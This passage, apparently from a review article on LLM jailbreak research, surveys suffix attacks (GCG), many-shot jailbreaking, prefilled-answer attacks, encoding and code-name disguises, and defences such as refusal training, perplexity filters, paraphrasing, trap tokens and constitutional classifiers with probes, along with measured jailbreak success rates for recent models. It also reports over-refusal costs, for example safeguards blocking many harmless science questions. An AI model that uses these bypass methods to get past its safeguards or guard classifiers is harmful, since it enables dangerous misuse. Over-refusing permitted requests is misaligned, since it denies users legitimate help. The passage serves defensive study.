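Qi and colleagues' experiment with supplied openings is causal evidence that the first few tokens of an answer matter, but it didn't involve suffixes. Other evidence suggests that suffixes do more than produce an agreeable opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the opening, adding a GCG suffix still made a harmful answer more likely than adding a meaningless suffix did. When they blocked the suffix's path to the last tokens, most attacks failed even though the answer already began by agreeing.

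Shallow training is also a poor predictor of which models a suffix will break. Qi and colleagues found shallow training in Llama 2 and Gemma, but versions of both were among the models on which Meade and colleagues measured no average gain from transferred suffixes. Shallow training explains why a suffix can succeed by changing the first few words of a model's response, but not why a suffix built on one model would change those words on another.

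### An attempt to make a model less like the others

If similar representations let attacks transfer, making a model's representations less similar to other models' should stop those attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues tried this in September 2026 with a defence called AnchorRep. They fine-tuned a model on only 30 harmful requests, and no attacks, so that its representations of those requests were arranged differently from those in a second model, the anchor. The training also moved these representations towards the refusal direction and penalized changes to the model's behaviour on harmless text.

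On Mistral-7B, the defence cut the success rate of transferred suffixes from about 36% to 1%. The researchers also applied it to four other models, but a manual check found that transferred suffixes had worked on those less than 3% of the time before the defence, so the evidence comes mostly from Mistral.

The paper's comparison casts doubt on the explanation. The researchers retrained Mistral the same way, but without pushing its representations away from the anchor's.

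| Measure on Mistral-7B | Full defence | Without the push from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the anchor on harmful requests (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Success of suffixes from other models | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Rise in refusals on a test of over-refusal | 4.1 points | 32.4 points |

Transfer disappeared even though the model was still about twice as similar to the anchor. The second version refused far more requests that only sounded harmful, so general caution may have stopped the attacks. The push from the anchor seems to have made the defence less disruptive, but the defence stopped transfer without it. The push alone also brought attack success close to zero, but at that strength it spoiled the model's ordinary answers, so that isn't a clean test either.

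Stopping transferred suffixes also left much of the underlying weakness in place. When the researchers ran GCG directly on the defended models, it still succeeded against Mistral on 40% of requests and against Vicuna on 54%.

Wertheizer and colleagues also studied how suffixes transfer from one request to another. They tested 15 suffixes from five source models on 29 new requests to undefended Mistral. Suffixes with a high loss, which GCG had optimized less successfully, worked 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. They suggest that further optimization fits a suffix too closely to its original request. Zou and colleagues had given a similar explanation for why transfer to closed models declined late in their search.

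A second experiment in the same paper points slightly the other way. The researchers stopped GCG at different stages and tried the suffixes on eight other requests, where they worked 30% of the time after 10 steps and 36% after 500. This comparison is fairer because it follows the same searches over time, whereas the 15 suffixes differed in source model and original request as well as loss. Together, the results suggest that a suffix gains most of its general effect on Mistral early in the search, but not that stopping early makes it better. They may not apply to other models, since suffixes carried over less than 1% of the time on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna.

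### Which explanations also predict failure

Differences between models explain some failures to transfer, but not all. In the prompt injection tests by Hofer and colleagues, strings built on a small Qwen model kept some of their effect on larger Qwen models but had almost none on GPT-5 or Claude. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image that broke one model did not often break another, even when both contained the same language model.

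Wertheizer and colleagues report a strong correlation between similarity and transfer within model families (0.91, where 1 would be perfect). But 15 of the 26 pairs are relatives of Mistral, which are nearly identical by this measure and mostly easy to break. Another 10 are from a group around Llama, slightly less similar and mostly harder to break. That contrast could produce much of the correlation. Between families, the correlation was negative (−0.34), so more similar models had slightly less transfer. Transfer between families matters more to an attacker who builds a suffix on an open model to use against another company's chatbot.

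The target's own robustness seems to matter more. The same paper reports success rates for suffixes from 19 source models on each of 19 targets. Suffixes from every source worked at least 60% of the time on NeuralChat, a relative of Mistral, but no source's suffixes worked more than 1% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Suffixes built on Vicuna worked on only 1% of requests to Llama 2, even though the two models are close relatives with very similar representations. Suffixes built on Llama 2 worked on 67% of requests to Zephyr, a relative of Mistral that is very unlike Llama 2.

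Many of the suffixes hardly worked on their own source model (17% for Vicuna), so they were a poor test of transfer. The table also counts requests that weakly trained models such as Zephyr might have answered without a suffix. Still, the pattern agrees with Meade and colleagues' finding that how developers train a model to refuse strongly affects how well it resists suffixes. Differences in this training would also explain why transfer between two models can work well in one direction and badly in the other.

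The refusal direction and hijacking can also explain why a suffix fails, because one that barely changes the target's activations is unlikely to work. But measuring either requires running the suffix on the target and inspecting its internals, and an attacker who can run the suffix can already check whether the model complied.

These explanations could all be true, because they concern different stages of the same process. Training on similar answers may give two models similar representations. A suffix may then crowd out the harmful request in both, push both away from refusal, and get both to begin an answer that their safety training does little to interrupt. If the target model has learned to refuse more firmly, the same push may not be enough. None of these studies follows the whole process from one model to another.

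The causal evidence is strongest for the separate stages. Distillation improves transfer between models, blocking attention stops suffixes on a single model, and changing the refusal direction changes whether a model refuses. Evidence that similar representations themselves cause transfer is still mixed.

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion weights or fewer. Angell and colleagues included models with up to 70 billion, but their largest student had 14 billion. Outside researchers can't measure the activations of GPT or Claude models, so they can't check whether suffixes affect those models the same way. They could still repeat the distillation experiment with a closed model as the teacher, because the experiment needs only the teacher's answers to harmless questions.

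## Training and filtering against both attacks

Developers usually respond to a new jailbreak by training their model to refuse it. If jailbreaks are systematic in the sense that more of the same safety training doesn't remove them, this response should keep falling short. Many-shot jailbreaking is a good test case because researchers can measure how its success rate changes with the number of examples in the prompt, and so can tell whether training stops the attack or only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt.

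### Training raises the curve without flattening it

Anil and colleagues measured the many-shot curve at several points during a model's ordinary safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the curve's offset, which made harmful answers less likely. Neither lowered its exponent, so extra examples helped the attacker as much after training as before.

Reinforcement learning can also sharpen or flatten a model's word probabilities overall, as changing the temperature does, and this alone might have moved the curve. The researchers tested this by measuring the curve at six temperatures. Even the best setting changed the offset far less than reinforcement learning had.

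They then trained the model on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples, some harmful and some harmless, and a correct final answer that was always harmless. In tests with up to 30 examples, the offset had risen again but the exponent had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten examples gave the same result on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, even when attacks made up half of the training prompts. The floor didn't move noticeably either.

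After the supervised training, examples of harmful answers in the prompt still affected the model, but examples of harmless answers no longer did, presumably because it already gave such answers without them. The training had changed the model's default behavior, but the model could still learn from its prompt to give harmful answers.

Such training only delays the attack, because if it raises the offset without changing the exponent or the floor, the attacker can still succeed by using more examples.

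Training that only increases the number of examples the attack needs may still protect a model with a limited context window. If the attack needs 256 examples and the window holds 200, the attack fails. Anil and colleagues accept this possibility, and they think ordinary safety training already deals with short versions of the attack. But adding another jailbreak to the prompt lowers the offset, which could reduce the number of examples needed enough to fit them in the window.

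The evidence for a fixed exponent is also limited. The tests of training on the attack stopped at 30 examples, and the researchers left open whether a different kind of training would work better.

### A warning in the prompt

A company can also change a prompt before the model receives it. Anil and colleagues tested two ways on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions. One put 20 other harmful questions, each with a refusal, before the attacker's text. The other added a paragraph before the attacker's text, warning that the question might be a trick, and a short reminder after it. Against attacks with 205 examples, the refusals reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%, but the warning and reminder reduced it to 2%.

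The paper's main text says these questions were about deception, while an appendix says they came from all the harmful categories. The appendix is probably right, because in the paper's main experiment prompts with 205 examples succeeded on 73% of deception questions but averaged 59% across the four categories, which is much closer to the 61% here.

Anthropic's blog post reports the same drop from 61% to 2% but describes the method as one of several that involve "classification and modification of the prompt". The paper mentions only the warning text, not a classifier. Anthropic may have used a classifier in its products to decide which prompts should get a warning, but the 2% figure is evidence only for the warning.

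The result is impressive for a few sentences of text, but the researchers didn't measure whether the warning made Claude refuse harmless requests or become less useful in other ways. They also didn't test attacks designed to get around the warning.

### Training on longer and more varied attacks

In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery disputed the finding that training leaves the exponent unchanged. (Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's paper.) They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a refusal or a polite answer. The others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. Half of the attacks used made-up speaker labels, which an attacker would need if a company deleted the model's real speaker markers from users' messages.

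This training flattened the curve, whose fitted slope in the insult test went from −0.013 to 0.001. With 48 examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 4% of the model's answers appropriate before this training and 100% after it. On three sets of harmful requests, the share of appropriate answers rose from 56–79% to 96–99%. Deleting the real markers by itself stopped nearly all the attacks in the harmful-request tests, but not in the insult test.

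The side effects were small. The retrained model refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous than the original did, and it did as well as before on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt. Its score on a standard test of conversation fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which could easily be chance. In long harmless conversations, though, two judge models preferred the original model's replies more than half the time and the retrained model's about a fifth of the time.

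Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked because it included made-up labels. Without them, the model learned to resist only the kinds of attack it had seen. Attack length may also explain part of their disagreement with Anil and colleagues, who trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested on 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful requests or 65 insults and stopped testing at 48, so they never tested an attack longer than those in the training data. They also kept prompts within 8,192 tokens, although Kim and colleagues have run Llama 3.1 models on 128,000 tokens.

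On one set of harmful requests, the curve still sloped downwards after training. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the model would begin to fail there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, so in this case their training also only delayed the attack. On the other two sets and the insults, the curve was level or rose slightly. For a small model and fairly short prompts, this contradicts the idea that training can only raise the offset. The result is also compatible with Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because this kind of training could weaken one of the conditions it depends on.

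### Letting the model reason for longer

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested a defence that involves no training on attacks. They varied how much reasoning two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, wrote out before answering.

In one set of many-shot tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker filled that passage with solved problems whose wrong answers followed a pattern, such as always being 42. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned the pattern and 42 as a possible answer, then traced the instruction to give that answer to the passage it had to ignore.

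The results for harmful requests were less encouraging. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, which left little room for improvement. When the researchers reworded the requests in the past tense, success reached 25%, and more reasoning didn't seem to reduce it. They attributed this to ambiguity about what counts as harmful. For example, asking how people used to get away with plagiarism can produce an answer that a judge model marks as harmful even though it breaks no clear rule.

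That explanation is reasonable for their example. But it means the strongest evidence for this defence comes from problems where the model was told exactly what to ignore, which rarely happens in real jailbreaks.

Forty people also tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each one at the other four.

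| Level of reasoning | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

More reasoning roughly doubled the work of finding a jailbreak, but reasoning levels 2 to 4 took about the same number of attempts. Even at the highest level, people succeeded after about 23 attempts.

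Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Many-shot attacks with 64 examples succeeded more often when a prompt got the model to reason less, especially on o1-mini. At all but the lowest level of reasoning, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

### Filtering and rewriting suffixes

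Many-shot prompts consist of ordinary text, but GCG's suffixes usually look like nonsense, which makes them easier to detect. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that blocks any prompt with a higher perplexity than the most unusual plain request in AdvBench. It caught at least 99% of the prompts with GCG suffixes on each of five open models.

An attacker who knows about the filter can change the loss so that the search also favours natural-looking text. GCG struggled to find suffixes that looked natural and still worked. When perplexity made up 10% of the loss, the attack nearly always passed the simple filter, but a stricter filter that checked ten tokens at a time still caught about 80% of attempts. Giving perplexity more weight made the attack ineffective. Attacks on images usually get past detectors much more easily.

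The simple filter also blocked 6% of harmless prompts, and the stricter one blocked 9%. Jain and colleagues considered blocking about one in ten ordinary requests unacceptable. They suggested using the filter to select prompts for further checks instead of rejecting them outright.

In another defence, ChatGPT paraphrases the prompt before passing it on, which usually removes the suffix. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three models complied with after this paraphrasing.

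| Model | Request alone | With suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco but did little for Alpaca, which complied with most harmful requests anyway. It also lowered scores on a test of ordinary instructions by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspected that the loss would be greater for prompts that contain examples to learn from.

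Someone with the paraphrasing model's weights could search for text that the model would turn back into a working suffix. The researchers got Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, to reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string. This attack would be much harder if the company kept the paraphrasing model private.

A gentler defence splits words into smaller tokens than usual, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This disrupts a suffix that depends on an exact sequence of tokens. It cut the attack's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it also made the model slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix.

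Training was the least effective defence in this study, but the researchers couldn't test it properly. Adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, needs a constant supply of new attacks, and a single suffix can take hours to find. The researchers instead trained the model to refuse harmful prompts written by people. In the best case, the success rate of harmful requests without a suffix fell from 95% to 89%, but with a suffix it fell only from 96% to 95%. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it repeated the same token for almost every prompt. These results suggest that learning to refuse plain requests doesn't protect a model from suffixes, but they provide little evidence about training on suffixes themselves.

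### Training the model so that the search fails

Later methods tried to make models harder to attack without requiring developers to collect every possible attack. In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts the internal activations that lead to a harmful answer. The model should then fail to complete the answer even if a jailbreak gets it to start. Circuit breakers address a weakness in ordinary safety training, which Qi and colleagues found mainly affects the first few words of a response.

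In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the suffix search fail. They chose tokens as traps and fine-tuned the model so that a suffix containing a trap had a lower loss than a similar suffix without one. GCG and related attacks search for the lowest loss, so they tend to select suffixes that contain traps. But the training keeps the loss of those suffixes high enough that the model should still refuse.

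Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suffix containing a trap has a loss of 8 and every suffix one swap away has a loss of 10. A search that accepts only improvements will stop there, yet a loss of 8 means the model gives the agreeable opening with a probability of only about 0.03%.

The researchers expected that a suffix that succeeded would usually contain trap tokens, so the developer could recognize it. They report an average attack success rate below 0.01% and say they could trace 87.9% of suffixes. The defence adds no computation when the model runs, and they found it also works against attackers who know the traps.

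The traps may not account for all of the protection. The training raises the loss of trap suffixes and requires ordinary suffixes to have an even higher loss. It therefore teaches the model not to comply after random strings in general, which could protect it even if no search fell into a trap. The method also applies only to suffixes, which many-shot attacks don't need.

A defence can look strong because nobody has designed an attack for it. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, who helped develop GCG, and colleagues reported that they had broken many published defences with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

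### Separate models that check the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that Anthropic trained to guard a chatbot, rather than relying on the chatbot to refuse. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, and had a language model generate training conversations from it. The list might allow questions about household chemicals but forbid questions about how to obtain restricted ones. The researchers also translated and reworded the conversations and added known types of jailbreak.

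The output classifier doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can block a harmful answer whether the attacker used a suffix or hundreds of examples. Sharma and colleagues list GCG and many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks this classifier counters. The input classifier is meant, in part, to catch prompts that ask the model to disguise its answer.

In the first test, participants could win up to $15,000 for getting a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a single jailbreak. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power to run.

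Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives results for a more practical version. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

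Human attackers did better in a public test that February. The system withstood their attacks for five days, but by the end of the seventh day, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that the 339 people who obtained an answer to at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Successful methods included encoding the text and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

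### A cheaper guard that reads both sides

These successes exposed a weakness in checking the answer separately from the prompt. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the prompt in which the user made this a code name for certain chemicals. Such disguises also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two similar attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They worried that attackers would find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

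The researchers first built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce that, they added a smaller classifier that screened conversations first and passed on only the suspicious ones.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. The probe takes the activations that Claude has already computed for each token, multiplies them by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. This costs almost nothing. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores:

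final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
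| Small and large classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in security. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts against the final system, and 13 in 695,000 against the earlier pair. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if each attempt is independent. The systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference to the first comparison.

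Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the earlier pair in the table, refusals fell by only about a third.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours. Participants in the bounty programme for the system with small and large classifiers didn't find one either, but experts outside the programme did, after considerable effort and with automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in one programme is therefore weak evidence that none is possible.

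### What the guards concede

Developers who use these classifiers are in effect conceding that safety training can't be relied on to make a model refuse. In the 2025 test, Claude alone failed against 86% of the jailbreak prompts. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, without changing Claude itself. The probe makes the unreliability of safety training clearer, because it can detect signs of harm in Claude's activations while Claude is writing a forbidden answer. The activations evidently contain some of the information needed to refuse, but Claude doesn't always act on it.

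The classifiers make the system as a whole much harder to jailbreak. An attacker has to use the same prompt to get a useful answer from the chatbot and hide it from the classifiers, and hiding it can make the answer less accurate. Anthropic can also respond to a new threat by revising the constitution and retraining the classifiers, without retraining Claude.

But the guards are also neural networks and can have the same kind of weakness, as Kolter's group showed when it used GCG against Llama Guard. That attack relied on Llama Guard's public weights. Anthropic, however, keeps its classifiers private, so an outsider would need an attack that transfers or very many queries. The published tests also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well the method would work for fraud or hate speech, where it may be harder to separate allowed requests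 from forbidden ones. And a company can't impose a separate guard on an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one.

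## 2025 and 2026: do larger models or greater effort make jailbreaks harder?

By 2025 some leading companies had stopped relying on refusal training alone, so attackers of their chatbots had to get past both a model and the safeguards around it. Most tests measure the two together, so when a chatbot becomes harder to jailbreak, the model may have improved or its developer may have put more work into protecting it.

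### From ten minutes to seven hours

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, try to jailbreak leading models. They look for universal jailbreaks that get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found one in every system they tested.

Jailbreaks had become harder to find, at least for some systems. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards, with a jailbreak that was already public. The second system took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

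This comparison covers a single pair of systems, and the institute doesn't name them, so they may come from different companies. The time also depends on the attacker's skill and luck. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), whose team at the institute does this testing, calls the time a "pretty rough metric" and gives two more comparisons.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
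|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The last row is the best evidence that effort matters. Both times are for the same model, so general capability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes it to companies' work on a narrow set of dangerous requests. The institute adds that some subjects are easier to defend because they have fewer harmless uses, so effort may not account for the whole gap.

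### What an R² of 0.097 means

When Davies started this work, some people expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse. To check, he used data from a public competition in which people attacked many models in a variety of situations. The institute ran the competition with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Davies compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found an R² of 0.097.

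R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line based on another accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Here, differences in GPQA scores account for 9.7% of the variation in resistance, a correlation of about 0.31.

Suppose resistance scores typically differ from the average by 10 points. Someone who guessed the average for every model would typically be wrong by 10 points. Someone who used the GPQA scores would be wrong by

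10 × √(1 − 0.097) ≈ 9.5 points

A model's capability barely helps predict how resistant it is to jailbreaks. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but the effect was small compared with the 40-fold difference between the two systems.

A low R² doesn't show what causes the other 90% of the variation, and the graph doesn't measure how much each company spent on defence. If companies with capable models also spend more on safeguards, that spending may explain even the weak link with capability. GPQA is also only one test, which Davies calls flawed, and a better measure of capability might give a stronger link. His conclusion that effort drives the improvement depends more on the comparison within one model and on his team's work with the companies than on the graph.

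Rankings by F5, which sells security products, also show that highly capable models can rank low on security. In August 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 ranked 4th of 31 on capability and 24th on security, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked 6th and 28th. MiniMax-M3, another open-weight model, ranked similarly on both, at 9th and 10th.

### Larger models and the cost of a jailbreak

A model's capability, as measured by GPQA, depends on its data and training as well as its size. Comparing sizes within a family removes some of these differences. *HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within six families, while Anil and colleagues found that larger Claude 2.0 models needed fewer examples before a many-shot attack worked. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that larger and more capable models can be more vulnerable to some attacks that use fine-tuning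 to remove refusals. These studies used different attacks, so they don't show that larger models are weaker in general, but none of them gives developers reason to expect that size alone will make a model more robust.

A jailbreak of a more capable model can also do more damage. Cunningham and colleagues found that jailbreaks that disguise the text can make a model's answers less accurate. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

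The main reason seems to be that 19 of the jailbreaks put the text into a code, and stronger models are better at reading codes. GCG suffixes barely reduced any model's accuracy. These results mean that developers can't count on a jailbroken model giving poor answers. They don't show that capable models are easier to break, because the study measured how well a model answers under a jailbreak.

### The price of a jailbreak in July 2026

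FAR.AI has since tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500. The researchers used 360 requests for help with attacks, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They tried every jailbreak on a small sample of requests and retested only the most successful ones. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in one area.

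| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack on Grok worked in every area tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim. Its $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one area, and most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in only one.

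The figures for Claude and GPT are lower bounds. Even if 1,000 random attempts find nothing, about 0.3% of such attacks could still work. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even that rate could mean hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks.

The automatic judges probably undercounted universal jailbreaks. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the judges had wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the failed attempts but had missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Errors of this size still can't explain the gap between 385 and none.

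There is direct evidence that Claude Fable 5 could be jailbroken. The US government restricted access to it on 12 June 2026 because of a cybersecurity-related jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the problem was dealt with, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

The test also left out the strongest kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues excluded GCG and other methods that search for a prompt against a particular model, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. One of their 67 techniques resembled many-shot jailbreaking but used only a few examples. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would respond to a new suffix search or to hundreds of examples.

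### Rates for the newest models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 54 models, including newer releases. It measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using attacks of one or several messages. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, added on 18 November 2026, has a success rate of 5.7% for requests about chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, added the day before, has a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons.

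Even at these low rates, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would take about 12 attempts to have a 50% chance of jailbreaking Gemini 4 Neon on a chemical request, and about 49 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But real attempts aren't independent, and a company may suspend an account after repeated attempts. The rates also include jailbreaks that aren't universal, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts.

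Cisco researchers attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations, and found that the longer conversations succeeded more often against most models. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, but it fell on three Amazon models.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes this to new training techniques and cites automated tests and attacks by people inside and outside the company. It gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. Longer interactions also differ from many-shot prompts, which an attacker can send all at once.

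Published suffix attacks now mostly fail. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, tested four models on the GCG and PAIR attacks from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and scored their resistance out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 scored 100, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 99.5, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 93.5. Claude's weights are private, so its result was a test of transfer. However, developers have had years to train against these well-known attacks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high score was a poor predictor of its resistance to other jailbreaks.

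### Old weaknesses in new versions

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

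This is a different kind of transfer from the one Zou and colleagues studied. Two versions of one company's model probably share much of their data and training, so a weakness is more likely to survive from one to the next than to appear in a competitor's model. But this jailbreak was public, and DeepSeek could have tested for it before releasing the new version. The result shows that DeepSeek didn't fix the weakness, which doesn't mean it was unable to.

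In November 2026, FAR.AI reported an equally large rise in compliance with harmful requests in another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the beginning of its answer, using the same short text every time. Qi and colleagues had described this weakness in 2024, and a much more capable model still had it more than two years later.

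A newer version of a model may fix some of the older version's faults and keep others. The expert attacks in FAR.AI's July test included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The improvement in biology is uncertain because the judges missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks there. At that rate, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count.

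Good defences can also carry over from one version to the next. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models it found most robust.

### The model or its guards

FAR.AI tested all these models through the companies' interfaces, so its results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol include any filters the companies had added. Timm and colleagues think the robustness of both comes from more than a year of work on layered defences. That is plausible, because Anthropic had used classifiers since May 2025 and OpenAI had introduced several layers of protection that July. But a test of the whole system can't show how much each layer contributed. The clearest way to find out is to run the same attacks with and without the filters, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025.

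When Vals AI, a company that tests models, evaluated Claude Fable 5, it had Claude Opus 4.8 answer any question that Fable 5 refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the two together scored 93.18% on the hardest set of GPQA questions. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. Fable 5's safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37% of these questions. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the refusals mainly affect people who ask about advanced science.

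Some improvements clearly come from the model itself. When Cisco turned on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode and changed nothing else, the success rate of longer attacks fell by 44.83 percentage points. OpenAI's new training for GPT-6 Astra also changed the model, but its effect is harder to assess without figures.

Open-weight models depend much more on training alone for protection, because developers can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro had both learned to refuse direct requests almost perfectly, but this gave them almost no protection against the attacks FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service, though, where the company could have added a filter without retraining the model.

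More tests are beginning to separate refusals by the model from refusals by the company's interface. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones and resistance to common jailbreaks. It also distinguishes between these two sources of refusal.

### Grading jailbreaks by seriousness

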